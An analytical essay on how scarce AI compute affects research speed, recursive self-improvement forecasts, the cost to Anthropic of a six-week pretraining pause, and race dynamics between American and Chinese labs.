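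AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Suppose they take 30% of the machines previously used for experiments. If labour substitutes poorly for compute (σ = 0.5), a tenfold increase in labour then multiplies output by only 1.3, instead of 1.8. If labour substitutes well (σ = 2), output still rises about fourfold. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so this competition for machines has already begun.

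### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the labs should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

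The labs did that, and the basic estimate of σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of experiments it allows at the size of the lab's largest models, which gave an estimate of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If the price of a calculation halves in a year and the largest training run grows fivefold, an experiment at that scale costs 2.5 times as much. In the first version, labs buy more calculations as the price falls. In the second, they keep paying for frontier experiments even though the price is rising faster than wages, which suggests that they can't do without them.

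Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab's research compute was always one third of its training compute. That ratio looks badly wrong, since Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be distorted. The second would be affected more, because a fixed ratio implies that labs could run the same number of frontier experiments in 2024 as in 2014.

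Even the first estimate depends on how one calculates the price of compute. A different method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 makes a self-sustaining acceleration implausible. The table shows that the practical difference between 0.89 and 1 is small for the next few years.

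How much resource limits slow AI progress depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. A lab that can test an idea at a thousandth of the scale can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. If ideas often work in small models but fail in large ones, the lab still needs full-scale tests.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at large scale. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier-sized runs and 1.5 a year for small ones. Some of the progress usually credited to better algorithms therefore depended on having more compute.

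In the usual model, capability C equals algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. Ten times better algorithms are then worth as much as ten times more compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

*C = min(A, T) × T*

If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 without adding compute leaves C at 10,000, because the lab has no machines large enough to use the better algorithms. If T also rises to 1,000, C rises to 1,000,000. If progress works this way, even a brilliant automated research team with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making better models.

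The real world is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A lab that expected its compute to stay fixed would look for methods that work well on small runs, as university researchers already do. It would lose time changing direction but wouldn't have to stop.

The 4.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms and hardware therefore looks too high for a lab with little new compute. If algorithms improved at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year, the combined gain would be 2.1-fold, and a tenfold improvement would take about three years instead of 1.6.

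### Could AI speed up its own development on fixed compute?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would accelerate progress without more human staff or compute. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

Two of the three numbers have rough estimates. A 1% increase in research effort has raised algorithmic efficiency by about 1%. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, measured on a scale derived from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third number is how much one extra point on that index increases research effort. For the product of the three to be at least 1, this number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

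The estimate of the current figure starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure even lower.

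The figure is an average and seems to be rising, so it doesn't rule out an acceleration soon. But AI help also has limits that the average doesn't show. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found some improvements cheaply but largely stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns declined much more slowly.

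Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it more plausible that AI progress could accelerate on fixed compute. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each chip produces on those tasks. If AI became more efficient but couldn't take on new tasks, the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research. If it took on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to be divided among more tasks.

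Tadepalli models two limits on research. One is how much the existing chips can do, and the other is how much could be done with unlimited chips while some tasks still need humans. Progress accelerates only if both limits double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. He estimates that the human limit doubles 3.45 times and the chip limit only 1.07 times. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. It accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

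In his model, compute means the inference that runs automated researchers. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, which worry Whitfill and Wu, and Gundlach. Including those limits would probably lower the 49%. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that scarce compute must stop recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't show that a lab could ignore the scarcity.

Labs normally add compute as they grow. Better models earn more money, which labs spend on more chips to build better models still. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already active inside AI companies. Shortages weaken it because labs can't immediately turn more revenue into more chips.

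### How long a delay, and for whom?

For most of 2026, scarce compute probably delayed the computing capacity of labs that rent their machines by about three to seven months, and their research by less. The capacity delay was about three months if the labs got 70% of the compute they wanted, and about seven if they got half.

Slower compute growth could add a few months of delay over the next year or two. OpenAI's compute had been roughly quadrupling each year, while Anthropic aims to double its power capacity in 2027. Because newer chips do about a third more work per watt, that would multiply Anthropic's compute by about 2.7. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a lab whose annual compute growth fell from 4 times to 2.7 times would be three and a half months behind its old trend after a year.

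Much longer delays are possible after 2028, when higher costs and longer lead times could reduce growth for every lab. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a model previously expected one year later would take two years, and one expected three years later would take six. A smaller slowdown, or useful automation of research, would shorten these delays considerably. A delay of one to four years is plausible for abilities that current trends place around 2030, such as completing month-long projects half the time. The delay could reach seven years for completing such projects 80% of the time, and even for week-long projects if the slight levelling-off in Whitfill and colleagues' test is real. If AI research begins to accelerate on existing machines before then, the delay could be close to zero.

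Google can move its own machines to research, so it should lose less time than Anthropic or OpenAI. More chips would have done little for xAI, which had spare machines to rent out in 2026. Smaller developers that rent at market prices and can't sign contracts years ahead probably face the longest delays, although they have fewer customers competing for the same machines.

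## What does a pause cost a lab that is short of compute?

Shortages probably put labs that rent their machines three to seven months behind schedule. A lab that pauses also loses time, but it already has the machines and has to keep paying for them. Its chips lose value as they age, revenue from its next model comes later, and its researchers have to wait or change projects. But the lab can use the freed machines to serve customers or do safety research.

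Adding the rent to the other losses would count some of the cost twice. Anthropic owes most of its rent whether it trains or not. Reuters put the share of its contracts that it couldn't cancel, or had to pay for regardless of use, at about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total, IBTimes UK reports. A pause doesn't increase that bill. It changes what the lab gets for its money. Leaving rivals aside, the cost to one lab is roughly:

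*net cost = revenue lost later + cost of moving staff and machines − extra revenue earned now*

If the freed machines stand idle, the last term is zero, and the lab loses all the work they would have done. It presumably expected that work to be worth at least the rent.

### Where Anthropic's compute goes

Anthropic's prospectus gives its total compute bill for the first half of 2026 and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

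| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of the bill | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | At most 27% | Prospectus |
| Free access to Claude | At most 0.64 | At most 7% | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 5.93 | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Total | 8.95 | 100% | Prospectus |

The research figure is the total minus the other two uses. It is a minimum because the estimate for free access is a maximum. It also includes Anthropic staff's use of Claude, which would continue if the company delayed only pretraining.

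A year earlier, serving customers had accounted for up to 44% of a much smaller bill. Revenue then grew 14-fold while the cost of serving grew only 2.3-fold, so Anthropic could give research a larger share even while customers were waiting.

### Six weeks of rent

Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months from October 2026 come to $69.8 billion. If they were evenly spread, six weeks would cost about $8.1 billion, and the two-thirds for training, research and internal use would be about $5.4 billion. (The filing of 10 November raised the yearly figure to $70.7 billion, according to Observer, which adds only about $0.1 billion to the six-week bill.)

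A six-week delay in pretraining would idle much less than $5.4 billion of compute, because reinforcement learning, experiments and internal use would continue. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If Anthropic is similar and does a year's pretraining in three months, pretraining would use 40% of its research compute during those months. Delaying it for six weeks would free about $2.2 billion of compute.

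Compute bills also rise during the year, so spreading the annual total evenly overstates the cost of a pause near the beginning. Anthropic's compute cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that rate, six weeks of compute cost $4.6 billion, of which about $3.0 billion is for research and $1.2 billion for the pretraining run. Research could account for somewhat more than two-thirds of the bill, but even a 73% share, which assumes that free access cost nothing, would raise the first estimate only from $5.4 billion to $5.9 billion.

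A lab that owns its chips loses money through depreciation instead of rent. By the Foxconn chairman's figures, a one-gigawatt site loses about $900 million in value over six weeks, and switching it off for that time would save about $150 million in electricity. Scarcity reduces this loss. Even after prices fell in late 2026, the B300 rented for 58% more than a year earlier, so an owner who had left one idle for six weeks could still have rented it out afterwards at a good price.

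### What waiting customers would pay

Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that labs could stop building more powerful models and people could go on using today's exactly as before. A lab with a queue of customers could therefore sell more use of its existing models during a pause.

Anthropic's average revenue per dollar spent on serving customers is a poor guide to what a large block of extra machines would earn. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was about 6.8 times that spending. At the same ratio, the $2.2 billion of freed compute would bring in an extra $15 billion in six weeks. Anthropic's total revenue at its third-quarter pace was only $7.8 billion per six weeks, so its sales would have to almost triple immediately.

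The change between quarters gives a lower figure. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute bill rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so revenue rose by about $1.26 for each extra dollar of compute. This ratio counts all compute, including research and expensive short-term rentals. If only 27% of the extra compute served customers, revenue rose by about $4.70 for each extra dollar spent on serving them. Neither ratio isolates the effect of adding machines, because Anthropic also released new models and changed its prices.

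| Revenue per dollar of freed compute | From $2.2 billion of compute | From $5.4 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| $6.80, the first-half average for serving | $15.0 billion | $36.7 billion |
| $4.70, the third-quarter gain if 27% went to serving | $10.3 billion | $25.4 billion |
| $1.26, the third-quarter gain over all compute | $2.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| $0.50 | $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
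| Nothing, because demand is already met | 0 | 0 |

In practice, some freed machines would earn more than others. Suppose customers want to buy 40% more (an invented figure) than Anthropic can serve at its current prices. Those extra sales would be worth about $3.1 billion over six weeks, and serving them would take less than $0.5 billion of compute at the first-half average. The other $1.7 billion of freed compute would have no customers unless Anthropic cut its prices. Averaged over all the freed compute, the extra revenue would be about $1.40 per dollar of compute.

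Anthropic would keep roughly $2.5 billion of it, since partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, by Tom's Hardware's estimates.

Anthropic could also use the freed machines to replace the expensive short-term compute it rents, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion per six weeks. The company plans to replace this compute with cheaper machines as they arrive. Delaying a training run would let it replace some of the compute early, saving more than a dollar for each dollar of freed compute, even without new customers.

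Anthropic's contracts may not let it save that money in time. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, also paid the company about $5.0 billion that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two sums match but doesn't claim they are the same money. If they are, Anthropic couldn't have returned those machines during a pause from November to January, because it can't give notice on the first SpaceX contract until January and then has to wait 90 days.

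For most of 2026, Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use while customers waited. It evidently expected research to be worth more in the long run than immediate sales, so stopping some of that research is a real loss even when every freed machine is used to serve customers.

A short, partial pause should cost a lab little. A lab that divides its compute well moves machines between research and customers until the last one is worth about the same in either use, so moving a few more from research to customers loses little value. Moving many costs much more, because the lab gives up increasingly valuable experiments to serve customers who will pay less and less. If both values change linearly with the number of machines moved, moving twice as many costs four times as much.

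### Can the machines change jobs?

Labs can move machines from training to inference more easily than the other way round, because inference doesn't need such large clusters. A training cluster can serve customers, although its expensive network is then largely wasted.

Anthropic's shared pool includes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and a model needs different software to run well on each type. If Anthropic already serves Claude on the type of chip reserved for a pretraining run, switching those chips to serving could be quick. If not, the engineering could take up much of a six-week pause. Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its work among the four types, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

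Security can also make it harder to use the freed machines to serve customers. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. Opening them to ordinary customers would undermine the purpose of restricting them. Anthropic also moved some of its inference staff to safety projects, and it would need their skills to serve customers efficiently on the freed machines.

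Customer demand varies over the day, as Anthropic's off-peak offer in March 2026 suggests. If demand exceeds supply for only twelve hours a day, a chip freed by the pause has no waiting customer for the other twelve. The lab also needs the chips back when training resumes. It can raise usage limits for six weeks or sell capacity for non-urgent work at a discount, but it can't responsibly promise a large company more capacity for a year.

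Anthropic attributed its delay to work on security and alignment. The passage of its announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doesn't mention the machines reserved for the run, so it's unclear where that compute went. A commenter below the post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the time and compute for their later training stages. If so, Anthropic would lose little by pausing, but the pause would also do little to slow its progress.

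Some of the compute probably went to the safety work. For example, Claude uses inference when it helps Anthropic write in-house replacements for outside software. This work earns nothing directly, but it could end the pause sooner. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

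### When the next model comes late

Staff time is a small part of the cost of a pause. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety work, and then more than 100 others, out of a staff of about 5,300 (the prospectus figure, cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If 150 people moved and each costs $3 million a year, an invented and generous figure, six weeks of their time would cost about $52 million, compared with billions for compute. The larger loss is to the projects they left, since some of them were senior technical leaders.

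Later revenue is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. If the next model raised sales by 20%, it would add about $16 billion a year, and releasing it six weeks late would cost $1.9 billion.

A pause may cost a lab less if it is short of compute. If its machines are already full, it can't serve 20% more work just because more people want its new model. It can charge more, or serve more if the new model needs less compute per task. Scarcity therefore reduces the immediate cost of delaying a model whose main advantage is quality, but increases the cost of delaying a more efficient one.

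Anthropic continued to release more efficient models during the autumn, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2, which it promoted for its cost and speed, on 9 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the products Anthropic was selling that quarter arrived on schedule. The delays affected a training run and the general release of some newer models, which Anthropic is holding back until it gets better at detecting misuse. Any loss of revenue from the delayed run would come months later, after Anthropic had finished training and testing the model.

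Holding back a finished model can hurt a lab more immediately. Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Its revenue still rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter to the second, and it would have struggled to serve many more customers because its compute was already scarce. But it might have earned more by selling Mythos at a high price, so the growth doesn't show that waiting cost it nothing.

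Delaying a pretraining run delays a lab's overall progress by less than the length of the delay, because its other research continues and the run can use better methods when it starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

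Even if that three-day estimate is right, Anthropic might release its next product six weeks late, but with better abilities than it would have had on the original date. If the lost revenue were equivalent to a three-day delay, it would fall from $1.9 billion to about $130 million. Either loss is smaller than the $2.5 billion that waiting customers might bring in, so a six-week delay would still be profitable. If there were less unmet demand, or if switching compute between uses were slow, the delay could easily cost the lab money.

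Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the pause to cost little, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. MSCI was also adding Anthropic to some of its stock indexes that day, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares.

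### Weeks and years

Unmet customer demand can't cover the cost of a long pause. If Anthropic used all its compute to serve paying customers, it could serve at least 3.7 times as much as it did in the first half of 2026. Its plan to double its power capacity in 2027 would multiply its compute by about 2.7, so after a year it could serve ten times as much. Anthropic's sales have grown faster than that before, but it had new models to sell at the time.

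Anthropic's fleet could grow enough to end the shortage even without the machines freed from research. Suppose customers again want 40% more than Anthropic can serve, but demand stops growing when the lab stops improving its models. If the fleet grows 2.7 times a year, new machines would meet all of that demand in about four months. After that, machines taken from research would earn little unless the lab cut its prices or found new uses for old models.

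Anthropic's spending commitments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so six weeks would then cost about $13.4 billion instead of $8.1 billion. Its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, which equals about two and a half months of revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic is seeking more such commitments by giving discounts to large customers that accept fixed minimum payments.

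Customers without such contracts may leave if the models become outdated. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with others. Some people attributed the slowdown to the season instead. If one lab paused for a long time, how quickly it lost customers would depend largely on what its rivals released.

The table shows what would have happened to Anthropic's money if it had stopped developing new models in October 2026. As in the earlier estimate, Anthropic starts with $236.7 billion and $67.8 billion of annual revenue, pays every compute bill and spends $23 billion a year on other things. The monthly declines in revenue are invented.

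| Change in revenue | Money left after one year | Money left after two years | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $212 billion | $141 billion | Autumn 2030 |
| Falls 2% a month | $205 billion | $113 billion | Late 2029 |
| Falls 5% a month | $196 billion | $85 billion | Mid-2029 |
| Falls 10% a month | $184 billion | $57 billion | Early 2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive a year-long pause even if its revenue fell quickly. The second year would be much more expensive, mostly because of orders it had already placed. If revenue fell 5% a month, it would use up $41 billion in the first year and $111 billion in the second. But lenders and suppliers would react long before the money ran out. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

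A long pause, unlike a six-week one, also gives a lab time to reduce its bills. Leaving SpaceX would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year, and some of its conditional contracts might never take effect, but the Google, Amazon and Broadcom contracts would still run for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and does not cite the cost of unused compute as a reason.

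## Does scarcity make the race between labs harder to stop?

A lab short of compute can offset much of the direct cost of a six-week training pause by using the freed machines to serve waiting customers. But its rivals may keep training, and a lab that fears losing its lead may refuse to pause even if serving those customers would offset the entire direct cost.

### Why a race makes developers less careful

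*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

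If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams does best by choosing:

*s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1*

With five teams, µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With only two teams, both choose complete safety even at full enmity.

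If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader instead chooses s = ∆ ÷ e (again up to 1), where ∆ is its lead over the second team. A larger lead lets it take more care and still win. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42%, because the teams are often close in capability.

If chips add to capability, a shortage that mainly affects the followers widens the lead and makes the leader safer, while one that mainly affects the leader does the opposite. But each team in this model chooses only once, whereas real labs can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper on sharing technology in return for restraint, classes the model as static, with a known endpoint.

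### What a lab risks by pausing alone

A rough condition helps to compare the arguments about a lone pause. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured most of its terms. A lab gains by pausing alone for a time d if:

*B(d) > C(d) + V × [p(L) − p(L − r × d)]*

B is the safety benefit of the pause and C is its direct cost. V is the value of leading, and p is the lab's chance of ending up in the lead, which depends on its current lead L. The last term, r, is the number of months rivals gain on the lab during each month of the pause.

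Suppose a lab is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks, or a month and a half. Suppose also that each month of lead adds 5 percentage points to its chance of leading, and that leading is worth $500 billion. (Both numbers are invented.)

| What happens during the six weeks | r | Lead afterwards | Fall in chance of leading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stands still and rivals keep their usual pace | 1 | 1.5 months | 7.5 points | $37.5 billion |
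| The lab stands still and rivals move at half their usual pace | 0.5 | 2.25 months | 3.75 points | About $19 billion |
| Only pretraining stops, and the lab loses three days of progress | 0.07 | 2.9 months | 0.5 points | $2.5 billion |

The last row uses the upper end of Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay. A delay of that length would cost about as much as Anthropic might earn by using the freed machines to serve waiting customers, so the pause could pay for itself even without a safety benefit. Amodei sees the delay as a larger sacrifice, and in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he concedes that smaller research projects will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

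The effect of a pause can depend more on which work a lab stops than on how long it stops. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using new models to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping up this practice while AI took over the company's research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. In the example, a two-week delay causes nearly five times the loss of a three-day delay.

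In the table's first row, the safety benefit would have to be worth about $37.5 billion to the lab. A company valued at $1.1 trillion that cared only about its own survival would accept this cost if the pause cut its risk of ruin by at least 3.4 percentage points. Everyone else would suffer in a catastrophe too, so a much smaller reduction in risk could justify the same pause for society. A lab might therefore want a law requiring a pause that it wouldn't choose alone.

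The safety benefit also depends on what rivals do. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Getting there first therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if your rival is rushing, but rushing raises it by 40 points if your rival is holding back.

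Each side should therefore do what it expects the other to do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. A compute shortage would make the race easier to stop if it convinced each lab that its rivals couldn't rush. OpenAI's lease on a 10-gigawatt campus probably convinces its rivals that it can.

### Can rivals exploit a pause if they are short of chips?

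When one lab pauses alone, its rivals can catch up without spare chips by carrying on as planned, since their plans already allow for the shortage. Scarcity can keep them from speeding up, which would push r above 1, but it doesn't by itself slow their progress to half its usual pace, which would bring r down to 0.5. The world's stock of AI chips was still growing fast in 2026, and labs could protect their research by making customers wait. Among American labs, r was therefore probably close to 1 for a lab that stopped all its work.

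Scarcity makes it harder for rivals to take a paused lab's customers. If OpenAI's machines are full, it can serve customers leaving Anthropic only by turning others away or by taking chips from its own research, which would slow its progress. Google can make that trade more easily because it owns its chips. It kept releasing models in November while Anthropic delayed its training run. xAI had the most spare capacity but the least success finding customers.

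A pausing lab could also strengthen a rival by giving up capacity. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on machines from SpaceX, which owns xAI, through agreements running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If Anthropic returned those machines, SpaceX could train its own models on them or rent them to OpenAI. The scarcer chips are, the more a rival gains from the returned capacity. But leaving the SpaceX contracts takes 90 days' notice, so a six-week pause is too short to free any machines. Even in a longer pause, a lab can keep its machines and use them to serve customers, as long as it can afford the rent.

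Rivals might also slow down by choice. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. That would lower r in the condition above without any shortage of chips.

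The same model gives a reason to worry about scarcity. When there are few competitors, more resources can improve safety, because the competitors can spend more on safety without falling behind on capability. A lab short of compute may have to choose between an alignment experiment and one that improves its next product. But a lab under pressure can still put safety first, as Anthropic did when it moved staff from capabilities to safety while it was short of compute.

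A commitment can influence rivals only if they can see it. OpenAI wrote in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That might build trust, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, showing rivals how capable everyone is usually makes the race more dangerous. Information about each lab's precautions would be more useful to a company deciding whether to slow down.

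If a lab loses its lead by pausing, it may also become less careful about safety as it tries to catch up, which would undo some of the pause's benefit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants had no boards, lawyers or customers to restrain them.

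### Debts, shareholders and the value of leading

The shortage led Anthropic to order more compute than its current revenue can pay for. Its customers also move to new models quickly. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

Debt therefore raises V, because a lab that falls behind might fail as a company as well as lose some customers. If Anthropic's commitments raised V from $500 billion to $750 billion, the six-week standstill in the first row of the table would cost $56 billion instead of $37.5 billion. This is the clearest way scarcity makes pausing alone less attractive.

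Public shareholders could add to the pressure, because investors who bought shares at a valuation of about a trillion dollars presumably expect rapid growth. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who says that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

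Shareholders who dislike a pause can't outvote Anthropic's founders, who together control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But they can sell their shares, which could lower the price. A lower share price would make new shares less useful for paying suppliers and staff, and it could raise the cost of borrowing. The founders also can't force investors who dislike a pause to fund the next data centre.

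However, losing the lead for a few months hasn't ruined any of the main labs. TechCentral.ie notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, even though its models compared less well with others in that period. An early delay didn't do lasting damage either. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that this had "real commercial consequences". The company's annualised revenue still reached $81 billion in October 2026.

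If leadership keeps changing hands, an extra month of lead adds little to a lab's chance of leading in the end, and the table's 5 points per month is too high. But if AI takes over most AI research, the lab that automates first might pull further ahead each month. Anthropic told investors that it could lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. A lab that believes this will value each week of lead more as automation approaches, however many chips it has, so the pressure to race may be strongest when a pause would be most useful.

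### How far behind are the Chinese labs?

American labs also have to consider China. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both been open to a slower pace if Chinese companies would agree to it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. The risk of an American slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects several differing estimates of that lead.

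| Estimate | Months behind the US | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models | About 4 | Models that anyone can download, from any country, against closed ones | TechCentral.ie |
| Hassabis | About 6 | His own judgement | eWeek |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | About 7 | Average gap by date of public release | ChinaTalk |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 | Epoch AI's gap, plus two months for models that American labs keep internal | ChinaTalk |
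| Amodei | Rarely more than 6–12 | His own judgement | StanislavKrym |
| Institute for Progress | About 13 | Gap expected from compute alone | ChinaTalk |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 months behind American ones if they couldn't learn from American models. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. If training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a 16-fold advantage is worth about a year, so the estimate is plausible.

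Chinese labs close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks they gain a little more from other ways of following the leading labs, such as waiting until training data gets cheaper, using methods that American labs have already proven, or stealing secrets.

Export controls account for part of the compute gap. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips' memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can read its memory, has grown by about 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips. But export controls on high-bandwidth memory make it hard for Chinese companies to keep up that pace.

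The tighter US controls of November 2026 made compute scarcer for Chinese labs. They also freed machines in Asia, which made compute easier for American labs to find. This unequal shortage widens the American lead, whereas one that slowed both countries equally would not.

A six-week pause would not erase the American lead on any of these estimates, though a year-long pause would be much riskier. Even if every American lab stood still for six weeks while Chinese labs kept their usual pace, a seven-month lead would shrink only to five and a half months.

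American labs would lose less of their lead by using less compute than by stopping. The Institute for Progress values a 16-fold compute advantage at 13 months of lead. Since 16-fold is four doublings, giving up half their compute would shorten the labs' lead by about three months, and giving up three quarters would shorten it by about six and a half.

Chinese labs might also slow down if American frontier labs did. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held back new models for another six months, Chinese labs would lose six months' worth of new models to learn from. For China, r would then be well below 1.

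This doesn't help Anthropic if it pauses alone, because Chinese labs could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models. It also matters less if the labs have already made distillation difficult. Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers harvest 90–99% less data under its new safeguards. It expects attackers to find ways around them, and developers can still see each action a coding agent takes, which is valuable training data. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow anyway, which would give American labs more room to slow down.

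### What the labs will do alone

Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it would pause alone therefore depends on L in the condition above.

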